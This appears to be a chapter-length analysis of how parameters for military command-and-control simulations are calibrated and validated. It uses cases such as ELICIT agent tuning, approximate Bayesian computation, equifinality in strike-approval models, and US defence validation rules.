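A single model usually takes its values from several kinds of source. The US Army Armor Center's *Combat Synchronization Analysis* (1993) tried to estimate what tank units would gain by sending digital messages instead of talking over the radio. Its analysts took the layout of the radio nets from field manuals, and the times for individual reports from simulator experiments at Fort Knox in which leaders had to navigate and fight while reporting. The shares of messages that crews had to repeat or clarify, 30% by voice and 4% by digital link, came from an earlier study of company-sized units. The analysts also assumed that a report from a subordinate unit was out of date after ten minutes in the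 queue, and that platoon leaders spent half their time on work other than handling messages, but brigade commanders only a tenth.

No comparable measurements existed for battalions or brigades, and the US Army Armor Center considered it impractical to collect them. The Center modeled those levels from the manuals and assumed that handling a message takes the same time at every level. That assumption is doubtful, because a report that a company commander absorbs in half a minute may start a long discussion among a brigade's staff.

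Records of real battles are thin, which limits their use as a source of parameter values. Cady (2018), in *Using the National Training Center Instrumentation System to Aid Simulation-Based Acquisition*, describes an unusually thorough attempt to reconstruct one, the tank battle of 73 Easting in the 1991 Gulf War. A team reached the battlefield about two weeks later, interviewed the American soldiers, read the battle logs, and inspected vehicle tracks and wrecks. It could not always establish what had destroyed a vehicle, or when, and it knew less about the Iraqi side. The modellers still had to force their simulation to follow the actual course of the battle. A single battle, fought in a sandstorm against a weakened enemy, also cannot show how a parameter's value changes with the circumstances.

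Exercises provide far more data. At the US Army's National Training Center, instruments track hundreds of vehicles as they manoeuvre and fire lasers at one another. Cady used these records to estimate hit probabilities, rates of fire, spacing and speed, then replaced a standard combat simulation's default values with these estimates. Over 300 runs, the change had a highly significant effect on every outcome measured, including the ratio of losses. The source of the inputs therefore matters, but the exercise values may still be wrong, since soldiers facing lasers may take risks that they would avoid under fire.

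These records cover shooting and movement but not command. Cady notes that command and control inputs are "generally set by the analyst" building the scenario. An exercise could supply these inputs if the headquarters recorded when each request arrived, when an officer opened it and when the decision went out.

Without such logs, analysts ask officers. Someone who has worked in a brigade headquarters can probably give a rough range for how long the relay takes and say what tends to delay it. The estimate is a reasonable starting point, but if the same officers later judge whether the finished model looks realistic, they will partly be recognising their own opinions.

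Some values rest only on the designer's choice. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a planning tool under development at the US Army Cyber Institute, in which simulated soldiers learn by trial and error how to carry out a squad leader's attack. They earn 0.45 points for each enemy killed and lose 0.50 for each friendly soldier killed. They also earn 5 points for destroying the whole enemy unit and lose 5 if their whole squad is killed. If each side has ten soldiers, and leaving aside some small rewards for movement, an attack that kills all ten enemies but loses nine friendly soldiers earns 5 points, while one with no friendly losses earns 9.5. The rewards thus contain a judgement about acceptable losses that a commander would normally make. The designer could not have taken this judgement from a log, but could have asked officers what losses they would accept.

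### Tailoring agents to one ELICIT session

In 2010, Wynn and colleagues published the most detailed account of how abELICIT agents get their parameter values. They tried to create an agent to match each player in one human session at the US Naval Postgraduate School. The session had 17 named roles in the same kind of hierarchy as Manso's. Three players, including the leader of the When team, were absent or idle. The players filled in a survey about their habits.

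The researchers worked with 15 of the nearly 50 parameters in an agent and left the rest at their default values. They took what they could from the log, including when each player first answered, whom they shared clues with, and how often they looked at a website. Only one player, given the pseudonym Leslie, passed on all four dealt clues promptly, after 37 seconds on average, so only Leslie's agent shared clues before processing them. The researchers used the survey for what a log cannot record, such as whether a player read the newest clues first and how confident the player felt. Where the two conflicted, they trusted the log, because players did not always describe their own behaviour accurately.

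The researchers could not use either source to set two values, the general propensity to share and the amount of new information that makes an agent update its view. They chose these from their experience with the software, and at first every agent had the same values.

Then, in each of six rounds, they ran the agents, counted what each one did, compared the counts with the human log and adjusted the settings. In the table, the net difference is the human total minus the agents' total, so a positive number means the agents did too little. The last column adds up each player's difference, ignoring the signs. Wynn and colleagues give the individual differences but not this sum.

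| Round | Main changes | Net difference | Sum of differences per player, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial values from log, survey and experience | 162 | 256 |
| 2 | More sharing, lower thresholds for answering | −470 | 474 |
| 3 | Still lower thresholds for answering | −480 | 484 |
| 4 | Less sharing and posting by several agents | −16 | 154 |
| 5 | Answers allowed from 15 minutes, small changes to five agents | −37 | 111 |
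| 6 | One of those five changes reversed | −9 | 131 |

In the first round no agent submitted an answer, although 12 of the human players had. The agent for Dale, who led the What team, shared 28 clues, while Dale had shared 168. The researchers then raised the propensity to share too far, and in the second round the agents shared 626 clues, compared with the players' 295. They stopped after the sixth round because they expected any further change to undo earlier gains. They concluded that the agents mimicked the players' actions "quite well".

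The net difference of −9 out of about 600, or 1.5%, understates the error. The 600 includes the 68 clues that the game dealt to the players, which are not actions and match automatically. The people performed 532 actions. More importantly, in the net figure one agent's surplus cancels another's shortfall. The coordinator's agent performed 40 actions too many, while the agents for Dale and for Quinn, a member of the same team, performed 27 and 22 too few. Added up without cancellation, the differences total 131, about a quarter of the human actions. Tailoring roughly halved this total, from 256, while it cut the net figure by 94%. By this stricter measure the fifth round was better than the sixth.

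Even the stricter measure misses some errors, because too many actions of one kind can offset too few of another within the same agent. The coordinator's agent shared 76 clues, compared with the person's 29, but looked at websites ten fewer times. Counting each kind of action separately raises the final mismatch to 187, or 35% of the human actions. The coordinator is the main link between the four teams, so an agent that shares more than twice as often as the person could noticeably change how quickly clues pass from one team to another.

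Some of the final settings do not describe the players. The players gave their first answers after 40 to 49 minutes. To get the agents to answer, the researchers lowered the earliest time at which they could do so, in steps, to 15 minutes. They also cut the confidence thresholds of nine agents to 0.25, in most cases from 0.50, and let agents answer with information on one question instead of three or four. The researchers eventually found that the agents had failed to answer because of the fault described earlier, which prevented an agent from answering if no new clue arrived late in the game. The 15-minute setting therefore compensates for a programming error, and in the corrected program it would let the same agents start answering about half an hour before the players did. If the researchers had verified that part of the code first, they would not have needed to change the setting.

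The researchers could also adjust many values but had few measurements to match. Each of the 14 active players had 15 settings, giving up to 210 values, though many were the same for everyone. The researchers compared four counts per player: answers, posts, website visits and shares. They did not compare when the actions happened or whether the answers were correct.

The agents played with a different set of clues from the people, because the researchers had translated only one set into a form that the agents could use. Wynn and colleagues used their only session for tuning, so they had no second session to test the agents on. The small final difference measures how well they adjusted the agents to that session's counts. The study does show that the design is flexible enough to produce quiet and busy players in roughly the right roles.

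Chan and Ivanic (2010), in *Connections between communications and social networks using ELICIT*, assumed that the agents were valid models of people and cited the tailoring study as support. To examine lost and delayed messages, they cut several of the agents' thinking delays from the sample agent's three or four seconds to a tenth of a second. They also removed the websites and replaced the hierarchy with random networks. These were sensible choices for a study of communication links, but they left little of what the earlier team had matched to people.

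A later account suggests a broader basis for the agents. In *Introduction to ELICIT*, Alberts states that the designers used data from many human runs and matched agent settings to the patterns of several hundred people, and that "This process continues". The slides report no measure of how close the match is.

### Formal calibration methods

Statisticians have more systematic ways of doing what the ELICIT team did by hand. The simplest is to match summary statistics. The analyst picks a few numbers that describe the data, such as the average delay and the share of requests decided in time, and searches for the parameter values θ that minimise

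D(θ) = Σ wₖ (Sₖ(θ) − sₖ)².

Here sₖ is the k-th statistic in the data, Sₖ(θ) is the same statistic in the model's output, and the weight wₖ is usually larger for statistics that vary less by chance. Squaring the differences stops positive and negative ones from cancelling out. The result is a single best set of parameter values, but from that set alone the analyst can't tell how many others would have done nearly as well.

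Bayesian methods address that by assigning probabilities to a range of plausible values. They normally require a likelihood, a formula for the probability of the data given the parameters, but nobody can write one down for a headquarters with forty requests in its queues. *Simulation-Based Inference via Regression Projection and Batched Discrepancies* (2026) describes the family of methods that use simulated data instead. The oldest is approximate Bayesian computation, which compares summary statistics of the simulated and real data.

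The approval example shows how it works. Suppose that the division's log records only when each request arrived and when the decision came out. The total delay averages 10 minutes, with a standard deviation of 8.2. The analyst would proceed as follows:

1. Draw a relay mean and a deliberation mean at random, each between 0 and 15 minutes.
2. Simulate several thousand requests with this pair, and calculate the average and standard deviation of the total delay.
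3. Keep the pair if both numbers are within half a minute of those in the log, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat until several hundred pairs have survived.

A draw of 12 and 6 gives an average of about 18 minutes, which is too high, so the analyst discards it. A draw of 5 and 5 has the right average, but its standard deviation of 7.1 is too low, so the analyst discards it too. A relay of 7.8 and a deliberation of 2.1 give an average of 9.9 and a standard deviation of 8.1, so the analyst keeps this pair. Swapping the two values gives the same results, so the analyst also keeps a relay of 2.1 with a deliberation of 7.8. The remaining pairs cluster around 8 and 2 and around 2 and 8, and collecting more requests of the same kind will not remove either cluster.

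This takes an ordinary computer a few minutes with two parameters, but with 210, random draws would almost never fit the data closely. *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching* (2025) narrows the search in two steps, using data on diagnoses and deaths from a disease. Four rounds of history matching first rule out large regions of parameter values that cannot fit the data. Approximate Bayesian computation then searches the remaining values with emulators, which are fast statistical approximations of the model.

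Newer methods train a neural network to work backwards from output to parameters. In neural posterior estimation, the analyst draws many parameter sets, runs the model with each one, and trains the network to estimate which parameters probably produced a given output. The analyst then feeds in the real data, and the network returns a probability distribution over the parameters without further runs. In the sequential version, each estimate guides the choice of parameters for the next batch of runs.

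The training runs can take a long time if a single battle takes an hour to simulate. *Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models* (Zhang, Li and Tang, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer of them. One network compresses each simulated history into eight numbers, and a second learns to generate such summaries for new parameter values. The generated summaries take little computation to produce, and they help to train a third network, which estimates the parameters. On a model of a financial market, the method needed 90% fewer runs than the standard one and still came closer, on average, to the correct distribution. The researchers could check this because their market model is simple enough to have a usable likelihood.

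Most agent-based models have no such reference answer. A common check is to pick parameter values, simulate data from them, and see whether the method recovers those values with the right degree of uncertainty over many repetitions. *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (2026) applies this check to another financial-market model and warns that passing it does not establish the overall accuracy of the estimates. Because the data come from the model itself, the check also cannot show whether the model misrepresents real people.

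Bayesian calibration can explicitly allow for error in the model. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) sets out a framework in which an observation is the sum of the model's output at the best parameter values, a discrepancy between model and reality, and measurement error. But the data alone cannot separate the parameters from the discrepancy, so the analyst needs good prior knowledge of at least one of them. In the case of the ELICIT agents, the program's fault was a discrepancy, and the tuning compensated for it with a wrong value for the time of the first answer. A discrepancy term would have helped only if someone had already known that people start answering after 40 minutes and had fixed the parameter at that value.

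Ecologists developed another approach, pattern-oriented modelling, for systems in which any one measurement fits many explanations. The analyst collects several patterns from the real system, preferably at different levels, and rejects any version of the model that does not reproduce them all. For a headquarters, the patterns might be the spread of total delays, the desk where requests pile up on a busy morning, and how often officers ask for a message to be repeated. Each pattern is weak evidence by itself, but a wrong mechanism is less likely to reproduce all three by accident than any one of them. The method works best if the analyst picks the patterns before seeing which ones the model can produce.

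Researchers modeling military command and control have made little visible use of these methods since 2025. *Aggregate combat modeling using high-resolution simulation* (2026), one of the closest published cases, uses Bayesian estimation to find attrition rates, the kind of quantity that α and β represent in Lanchester's equations. It fits a simple model to casualty times from runs of a more detailed simulation, and it does not model messages or decisions. Better algorithms would not help much while timed records from real headquarters are missing.

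### Two headquarters with the same record

The two clusters of surviving pairs are an example of equifinality, in which different mechanisms or parameter values fit the same data equally well. *Large Population Models* (2025) points out that equifinality is a general problem for agent-based models, because chance affects their output and analysts observe only part of what happens.

Call the original headquarters, with a relay of 8 minutes and a deliberation of 2, the slow-relay headquarters. In the slow-decision headquarters, the relay takes 2 minutes on average and the deliberation 8. The chance that the total delay exceeds t minutes is the same in both:

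P(delay > t) = (8e^(−t/8) − 2e^(−t/2)) / 6.

The order of the two means does not affect the formula's result, since 8 plus 2 equals 2 plus 8. In both headquarters, about 38% of requests take longer than ten minutes, and the share decided in time is 0.463.

Heavier traffic does not help to distinguish the two headquarters. When two requests arrive together, the second has a 0.244 chance of success in either one. It has to wait for the first request's relay, then for the slower of the first request's deliberation and its own relay, and then for its own deliberation. Swapping the mean relay and deliberation times does not change the distribution of the total time.

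Now suppose AI software replaces the deciding officer and decides instantly, while the relay takes as long as before. Only the race between the relay and the target remains, so the chance of success becomes 10/(10 + 8) = 0.556 in the slow-relay headquarters and 10/(10 + 2) = 0.833 in the slow-decision one.

| | Slow relay (8, then 2) | Slow decision (2, then 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average total delay | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
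| Share decided in time by the officer | 0.463 | 0.463 |
| Share decided in time by instant software | 0.556 | 0.833 |
| Extra timely decisions per 100 requests | 9 | 37 |

Two models that fit the log equally well produce estimates of the software's benefit that differ by a factor of four. Even a perfect fit to total delays would give the analyst no reason to prefer either estimate.

The analyst needs timestamps for each stage to tell the two headquarters apart. If the log also records when each request reached the deciding officer, ten requests are usually enough. With ten, the stage with the longer true mean also has the longer recorded average more than 99 times out of 100. Without the extra timestamp, even ten thousand requests would not distinguish the two headquarters. A note of which desk the requests piled up on would be a rough substitute.

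However, the timestamp has to mark the moment when the software could start work on the request. A request may lie unread on the officer's screen for six minutes. If the software would pick it up at once, those minutes belong to the deliberation stage, because the software would eliminate them. If the request is waiting for a clerk to attach a map that the software also needs, they belong to the relay.

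The US Army Armor Center ran into this problem in its study of digital messages. Its sources generally gave only the total time for a report, without separating transmission from processing. This hardly mattered for digital messages, whose transmission took almost no time, but for voice messages the analysts asked experts to estimate the split. For a voice report of an enemy sighting during an attack, the model used averages of 1.3 minutes for transmission and 0.6 for processing. With these figures, a radio that made transmission instantaneous would save 1.3 minutes, but it would save only 0.6 if the experts had reversed the two. The study was meant to measure the benefit of faster communication, so its result depended partly on their estimate.

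Expert judgement can also hide the ambiguity. If an officer is confident that the relay takes longer, the analyst can restrict the random draws accordingly, and approximate Bayesian computation will return a single cluster around 8 and 2. The officer may well be right, but anyone who reads only the final distribution will think that the choice between the two headquarters came from the log, when it came entirely from the officer's judgement.

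Timestamps show how the headquarters worked when they were recorded. Once software decides instantly, the relay officer may check requests less carefully, or the brigade may send up twice as many, in which case the 8-minute figure will no longer hold. Economists call this the Lucas critique. *Large Population Models* summarises it as the observation that historical data alone cannot predict a policy's effects when people adapt to it. To learn how the relay changes, the division would have to try the software in an exercise and time the stages again.

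## What it means for a model to be valid

Whether a model of a headquarters is valid depends on what the division wants to use it for, and US defence rules define validity in terms of that use. Two models can reproduce the same log and still give estimates of the benefit of new software that differ by a factor of four.

### The official definitions

The main US rule is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), or Instruction 5000.61, which took effect on September 17, 2024 and replaced a 2009 version. It defines validation as determining how accurately a model and its data represent the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". Verification compares a model with "the developer's conceptual description and specifications", and accreditation certifies it for a specific purpose.

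A statement of a model's intended use has to cover the kind of problem the user wants to solve, how the user will apply it, and what kind of output the model will produce. Suppose a division wants to know what share of strike requests its officers will decide in time next month, so that it can keep enough aircraft on standby. The slow-relay and slow-decision models both give 0.463, so either will do. If the division instead wants to know how much instant software would help, at least one of the models is invalid for that purpose, although neither program has changed.

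Heath and Hill, in *Developing an Agent-Based Modeling Verification and Validation Approach*, argue that every simulation is, strictly speaking, invalid, because a finite model can't capture an infinitely detailed system and countless other models could represent the same part of it. This is true but matters little to a user. A road map leaves out nearly everything about a country, yet drivers can still navigate with it. Heath and Hill acknowledge that practitioners avoid the problem by judging a model against stated objectives.

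The instruction also makes the Defense Intelligence Agency the final validation authority for models of foreign forces, and each service the authority for its own forces in models that several organisations share. The Army therefore decides whether a simulated Army headquarters in such a model is realistic enough. Its officers know the subject best, but the Army may also be using the model to justify a purchase.

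### Concept, mechanism, output and prediction

A model can be valid in one respect and not in another. For models of command, it helps to distinguish the validity of the concept, the mechanism, the output and the prediction.

Conceptual validity means that the model includes the people, things and relationships that matter for its use. *A Risk-Based Validation Approach for Irregular Warfare Models* (Bair, Weisel and Brown, 2010) examines a US Army model of how civilians respond to a counter-insurgency campaign. Its agents judge security, government and infrastructure, and pass on news to people like themselves. They have no memory of past events beyond what remains in their current beliefs. That may be acceptable if a commander wants to know how news of one raid spreads, but it could be a serious omission if the question is how a village will react to a third broken promise. The paper calls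 the lack of memory a possible limitation, depending on how each application sets up the agents' beliefs.

A valid mechanism produces its results in the way the real system does. Suppose 40 strike requests arrive each morning, 32 with good evidence and 8 with poor, and the divisional officer approves only those with good evidence. A simulated officer who approves each request at random with a probability of 0.8 will also approve 32 on average. Then the enemy sets out decoys, and 16 of the 40 requests rest on poor evidence. The real officer now approves 24, while the simulated one still approves about 32. An analyst who had compared only the approval rates before the decoys appeared would have had no warning of this error.

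A model has output validity when its results agree with observations. Dupuy (1990), in *Military History and Validation of Combat Models*, defined validation solely as confirming that a model's outputs are consistent with the real process. The random officer is valid by this definition until the decoys appear.

Bair and colleagues treat validation as a hypothesis test in which the analyst assumes the model is valid unless there is enough evidence against it. The less data a division has, the more models will pass such a test. If the division has logged ten requests and its officers decided five of them in time, a standard test at the 5% level rejects neither a model that predicts 25% would be decided in time nor one that predicts 75%. It would be safer to ask the analyst to show that the model's error is small enough for its intended use, so that missing data would count against the model.

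Even ample data can support a model but not prove it, because a wrong model might match the data too. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) explain that inferring a model is right from such a match commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. They conclude that observations can partly confirm a model, and that analysts can judge models only relative to one another.

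A model has predictive validity if it gets results right before they are known. Davis and Blumenthal (1991) write in *The Base of Sand Problem* that the raw ratio of the two sides' forces has historically borne no relation to who won a battle. Adjusting the ratio for terrain, preparation, training and organisation makes sense of the results. But the values of some of these factors may not be known until the battle is over, so a model that uses them can explain past battles well and still be of little help in forecasting the next one.

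### When prediction can be validated

Hodges and Dewar, in *Is it you or your model talking?*, a RAND report of 1992, asked when anyone can establish that a model predicts well. An analyst has to compare the model's predictions with what happens and learn from the comparison how far to trust the next prediction. Hodges and Dewar argue that this is possible only if the situation meets four conditions:

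1. People can observe and measure it.
2. Its structure stays constant over time.
3. It also stays constant when conditions that the model leaves out vary.
4. Analysts can collect ample data to test the predictions.

An analyst needs both measurements and ample data to have enough to compare the predictions with. If the situation isn't constant, a good record may describe one that no longer exists. Eclipses meet all four conditions, so astronomers can state how accurate their next forecast will be. The conditions apply to the situation being modelled, so an analyst can't satisfy them by writing a better program.

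Command in war only partly meets the requirement for measurement, and even the reconstruction of the Battle of 73 Easting had gaps. A headquarters can record when a request arrived and who approved it, but not how an officer interpreted a report or what the enemy commander intended.

The structure doesn't stay constant either, because the enemy adapts. In the two-stage approval example, software that decides instantly raises the share of timely decisions from 0.463 to 0.556 if targets still stay for ten minutes on average. If launcher crews notice the faster strikes and start leaving after five minutes on average, the share falls to 5/(5 + 8), or 0.385, which is lower than it was without the software.

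A model's validity also depends on conditions it leaves out, such as fatigue in the approval example. If an exhausted officer takes six minutes to decide instead of two, the share of timely decisions falls from 0.463 to 0.347. Tests on rested officers alone would not show how accurate the model is on the third night of a battle.

A statistical test of predictions about command would need data from many battles fought under comparable conditions, and such data are scarce. NATO's eight historical cases included only one of its own combat campaigns.

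Command in war as a whole therefore fails the test, but some parts of it nearly pass. An observer can time two trained staffs passing messages over a working link in one exercise after another, so a model of that relay could build up a record of successful predictions. But whether decisions in war are timely also depends on how long targets stay in place, and a good record on the relay does not make forecasts of that any more reliable.

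The conditions are arguably matters of degree, since no social situation is perfectly constant and Hodges and Dewar's "ample" has no fixed meaning. That argument is reasonable for short-range forecasts, such as how many requests the same staff will approve next week against the same enemy. It is much weaker for delegation, which deliberately changes the structure and is therefore subject to the Lucas critique.

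### What an unvalidated model can do

Few models of war pass this test. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, considers the central models of combat almost entirely unvalidated and thinks most of them can never be adequately validated. He nevertheless identifies six legitimate uses for such models, including bookkeeping, helping people think of hypotheses, and arguing a fortiori, which means showing that a conclusion holds even on assumptions that favour the opposite one.

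A simple model can check whether a plan is consistent. Suppose a plan gives one relay officer 40 requests over a four-hour morning, and each one takes the officer eight minutes. The work takes five hours and twenty minutes, so the officer can't finish it in the morning. An analyst can find this contradiction without a theory of how officers think.

Researchers can also use models to generate hypotheses. Kewley's runs suggest that forces gain from letting units choose their own routes. The runs can't establish this for real forces, but an army could test it in an exercise.

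In the approval example, an analyst could use an a fortiori argument to show that software alone can't meet a commander's goal of having 70% of requests decided in time. The analyst favours the software by assuming that it decides instantly and is always right. If the relay still takes 8 minutes on average and targets stay for 10, only 56% of decisions come in time. The analyst doesn't need to know how long the deciding officer takes, but the argument still depends on the relay and the targets, and it fails if the software also shortens the relay.

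Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, starts from the premise that nobody can build predictive models of most of the systems that concern policymakers. In exploratory modelling, the analyst runs many versions of a model under different assumptions and looks for conclusions that hold across them. In the approval example, let r be the average relay time and d the average deliberation time, in minutes. Instant software saves the requests that would have survived the relay but not the deliberation, so the gain in the share of timely decisions is

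10/(10 + r) × d/(10 + d).

The gain is largest when the relay takes no time, and even then it is only d/(10 + d). If the officer's average decision time, d, is less than 2.5 minutes, the software can therefore add fewer than 20 timely decisions per 100 requests. The division can use this limit without knowing the relay time, as long as it accepts the rest of the model.

Exploration does not show how likely an outcome is. If the analyst draws r and d evenly between 0 and 15 minutes, the software adds at least 20 timely decisions per 100 requests in 62% of the draws. Narrowing the range for d to between 0 and 5 minutes lowers the figure to 12%, although nothing about the headquarters has changed. An official who reads the first result as a 62% chance of success is mistaking the analyst's choice of range for evidence about the headquarters.

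RAND's *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994) proposes validating the research strategy rather than the model. A reviewer would examine which set of models the analyst considered, how the analyst sampled from it, and whether the conclusions follow. In *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models* (2003), Bigelow and Davis suggest qualified verdicts such as "valid for exploratory analysis" and advise analysts to vary the uncertain inputs together instead of one at a time.

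A qualified verdict of this kind can support a decision that turns out well under every plausible assumption, but only if the truth lies among the assumptions the analyst tried. If every version of the model treats the software's errors as independent, a million runs with different delays will not show what happens when the enemy's camouflage causes the software to fail 40 times in one morning. Judging a model valid for exploration also does not justify quoting its output as a forecast, or claiming that delegation is safe because no run went wrong.

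### Risk-based validation

Analysts can rarely collect all the evidence that would be useful, so risk-based validation requires more evidence for uses where an error would do more harm. An error in a model of standby aircraft leaves some crews idle, but a model of software approval needs more evidence because an error may lead a commander to let a program order strikes on the wrong targets. Under the same principle in the 2024 instruction, organisations should balance their effort against the importance, risk and impact of using a model's results.

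Bair and colleagues distinguish three errors a user can make: rejecting correct information from a model, acting on incorrect information from it, and using it to solve the wrong problem. Validation is mainly about the second. The risk is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its severity, counting only outcomes that the model's information brings about. If a division would have bought a piece of software anyway, a misleading simulation of that software adds no risk.

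Suppose an analyst compares a simulated officer's decisions with past decisions by real officers, and they agree in every case. After 59 cases, the analyst can be 95% confident that they would disagree in less than 5% of such cases. Getting that limit below 1% takes 299 cases. Testing 59 cases might be enough for planning standby aircraft, but 299 or more could be needed for a decision to delegate strikes. Both calculations assume that the test cases are independent and resemble future ones, so a model could pass either test and still have a weakness against camouflage that never appears in the records.

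Under earlier risk-based schemes, analysts estimated how likely a model's limitations were to cause harm and then decided how much to test. Bair and colleagues object that analysts discover those limitations by testing, so the risk estimate should be a result of validation instead of guiding it from the start. They would stop testing once further results could no longer change the risk category. Testing for a low-stakes use soon reaches that point. Testing for a dangerous use can also reach it, if the risk would remain unacceptable whatever the remaining tests found, and the user should then refuse to accredit the model for that use.

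This approach has a weakness for models of command. The user, not the validator, determines the consequences, and a user who wants the software may rate a wrong strike as less likely or less serious than an outsider would. Bair and colleagues also concede that analysts often have to assess such risks qualitatively, because people can behave in too many ways to test and the data are sparse. A request for more evidence may therefore be impossible to meet.

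### The base of sand

The lack of evidence is an old complaint. Davis and Blumenthal developed their paper from a RAND workshop in December 1989, whose participants had all built and used military models. They argued that the Defense Department was spending heavily on faster computers and networked wargames while neglecting the content of the models, many of which stood on "a base of sand". Little money went into collecting data on how combat works.

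They found the criteria for accepting a model equally weak. An organisation might require a new model to give the same answers as the old one, only faster, or to match the impressions of the most senior officer concerned. When policymakers asked in 1989 for the smallest force with which NATO could hold its front, analysts gave figures ranging from 15 to 45 divisions and did not at first mention that they disagreed. In November 1990, when the United States was considering an attack on Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most of the models in use dealt almost exclusively with American forces on the defensive.

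Typical simulations of ground combat calculated losses in detail but reduced command and control to stereotypes hidden in their databases. In large wargames, officers came to believe that attacks fail without a big numerical advantage, because the models underestimated the effects of surprise and fast manoeuvre. Playing could therefore make them more confident in a false rule.

Davis and Blumenthal drew on their own experience rather than a systematic survey, but an official audit soon gave them some support. Elmer (1995), in *Issues and Challenges in Validating Military Simulation Models*, cites a finding by the department's inspector general that 95% of the models inspected had not gone through structured validation. Some of those models may still have been accurate, since the figure only shows whether the procedure was followed. Davis (1992), in *Generalizing Concepts and Methods of Verification,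 Validation, and Accreditation*, wrote that analysts had given too little attention to evaluating models of command and control decisions.

Davis and Blumenthal wanted a new Office of Military Science to sponsor historical research, experiments and comparisons between models. They opposed central accreditation and thought that whoever commissioned a study should judge whether a model suited it. They preferred the word "evaluation" because "validation" suggests more certainty than is possible in a science of war.

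*Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (National Research Council, 1998) examined the human side of these models and concluded that researchers were a long way from a general-purpose model of an individual mind or a military unit that would work in any simulation. It insisted that modellers tailor each model to a specific situation, because the tailoring stands in for the training and experience a real person or unit would have. It recommended detailed analyses of military tasks, a common framework for modelling command, control and communications, more data on human performance, and procedures for accrediting models of behaviour.

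These recommendations imply that passing tests in air defence does not validate a simulated commander for approving strikes near a village. They also make validation expensive, because each new task needs its own analysis and data. An army that reuses a simulated commander from an earlier simulation saves the cost of building one but must repeat most of the validation.

Since then, the rules have changed more visibly than the evidence. The instruction now requires organisations to record a model's version, intended use and limitations, and the sources and dates of its data. In December 2024, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) replaced a series of memoranda with a single manual for models used in operational and live-fire testing. The U.S. Army's *Management of Army Modeling and Simulation*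 (2025) revised the Army's validation policy the following May.

The Dupuy Institute, an outside critic that studies combat through historical data, reported in *Engaging the Phalanx (part 7 of 7)* (2019) that practice had not improved significantly across the industry and had regressed in some cases. Its *TDI Friday Read* (2019) adds that modellers still fill gaps in the data with expert judgement and have been reluctant to test the results against real combat. The institute has an interest in promoting historical testing, but Davis and Blumenthal made a very similar complaint from inside the modelling community.

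Werner, of the Pentagon's operational test office, explained in 2023 that evaluators will have to rely more on models because cost, safety, secrecy and ethics rule out comprehensive live tests of the systems now in development. The new paperwork should at least make weak evidence easier to spot. An organisation can still seek accreditation for a simulated headquarters whose relay time is one officer's estimate, but it has to list that estimate among its sources.

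## Tests against human teams and past battles

Modellers can get better evidence than one officer's estimate by comparing a simulated headquarters with people doing the same task, or with a battle whose outcome is on record. The ELICIT researchers compared their agents with human teams, and the UK defence laboratory compared its models with the Falklands War of 1982.

### Human teams in ELICIT

The first human evidence came from 26 trials at Boston University and the US Naval Postgraduate School, in which thirteen teams worked as a hierarchy and thirteen as an Edge organisation. According to Manso, the Edge teams were faster, more effective and more efficient, and shared more information. In a 2015 tutorial on NATO's research into C2 agility, Alberts reported that Edge teams averaged 0.193 for correctness in seven matched pairs of trials, compared with 0.025 for hierarchies. The Edge teams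 still made many mistakes, with an average error rate of 0.43, compared with 0.55 for the hierarchies.

These trials covered only two ways of organising a team. Manso and Manso (2010), in *N2C2M2 experimentation and validation*, set up all five NATO approaches with teams of 17 people. N2C2M2 is NATO's maturity model, which orders the approaches from Conflicted to Edge and predicts that organisations closer to Edge will share more information and perform better.

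There were 18 valid runs, an average of three to four per approach. The prediction mostly held. Conflicted teams came last on every measure, and Edge teams were best at spreading information and reaching a correct understanding. But Collaborative teams beat Edge teams on effectiveness and efficiency. The Coordinated hierarchy, which succeeds only if its coordinator gets all four answers right, came fourth on effectiveness, behind the De-Conflicted teams, which barely communicate with one another.

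With so few runs, chance alone could have put De-Conflicted ahead of Coordinated. The gap between these two and the higher-scoring Collaborative and Edge is probably more reliable, since Manso counts only the latter pair as highly effective with people. Even the better human teams scored below 60% for effectiveness in past ELICIT experiments.

### The same organisations with agents

In 2012 Manso repeated the experiment with software agents, using the same three types in every organisation. An average agent takes five seconds to process a clue, a fast one takes one second and a slow one takes nine. People in the less connected organisations might have been less inclined to share, but Manso decided that building this into the agents would bias the comparison.

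Manso chose one type for the coordinator, one for the four team leaders and one for the twelve members, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 compositions for each approach. Choosing a type for each of the 17 players separately would have given 129 million compositions. Edge teams have no ranks, but Manso used the same 27 compositions for them.

| Approach | Rank on effectiveness, people | Rank on effectiveness, agents | Mean effectiveness, agents |
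|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicted | 5 | 5 | 0.18 |
| De-Conflicted | 3 | 4 | 0.30 |
| Coordinated | 4 | 2 | 0.97 |
| Collaborative | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Edge | 2 | 3 | 0.95 |

Collaborative comes first and Conflicted last in both the human and agent rankings. The rankings differ mainly on the Coordinated hierarchy, which did poorly with people but was in the top group with agents.

In Manso's list of individual runs, the hierarchy scored 1.00 in all 18 runs with an average or fast coordinator and 0.91 in all nine with a slow one. It made no difference whether the other sixteen agents were fast or slow, because all 68 clues reached the coordinator either way.

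People are less dependable, and in one human run of the Coordinated hierarchy the whole team failed because the coordinator never submitted an answer. Smaller lapses also add up. If the coordinator needs ten particular clues, the members remember to post each one 90% of the time, and the coordinator notices 90% of the clues on the websites, then each clue has an 81% chance of getting through and all ten get through only 12% of the time. In an open organisation, a player can send a clue to sixteen people, so one person's lapse rarely loses it.

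Manso had largely ruled out such lapses when preparing the agents. The average agent had to be able to solve the puzzle in about half a run if it had the clues, and no agent withheld information. The runs could therefore show whether the contact table let the clues reach the coordinator, but not whether a human coordinator would cope with them. An analyst who saw only the agent results might recommend the hierarchy as the way to succeed with the least effort, but the human results would be a reason to avoid it.

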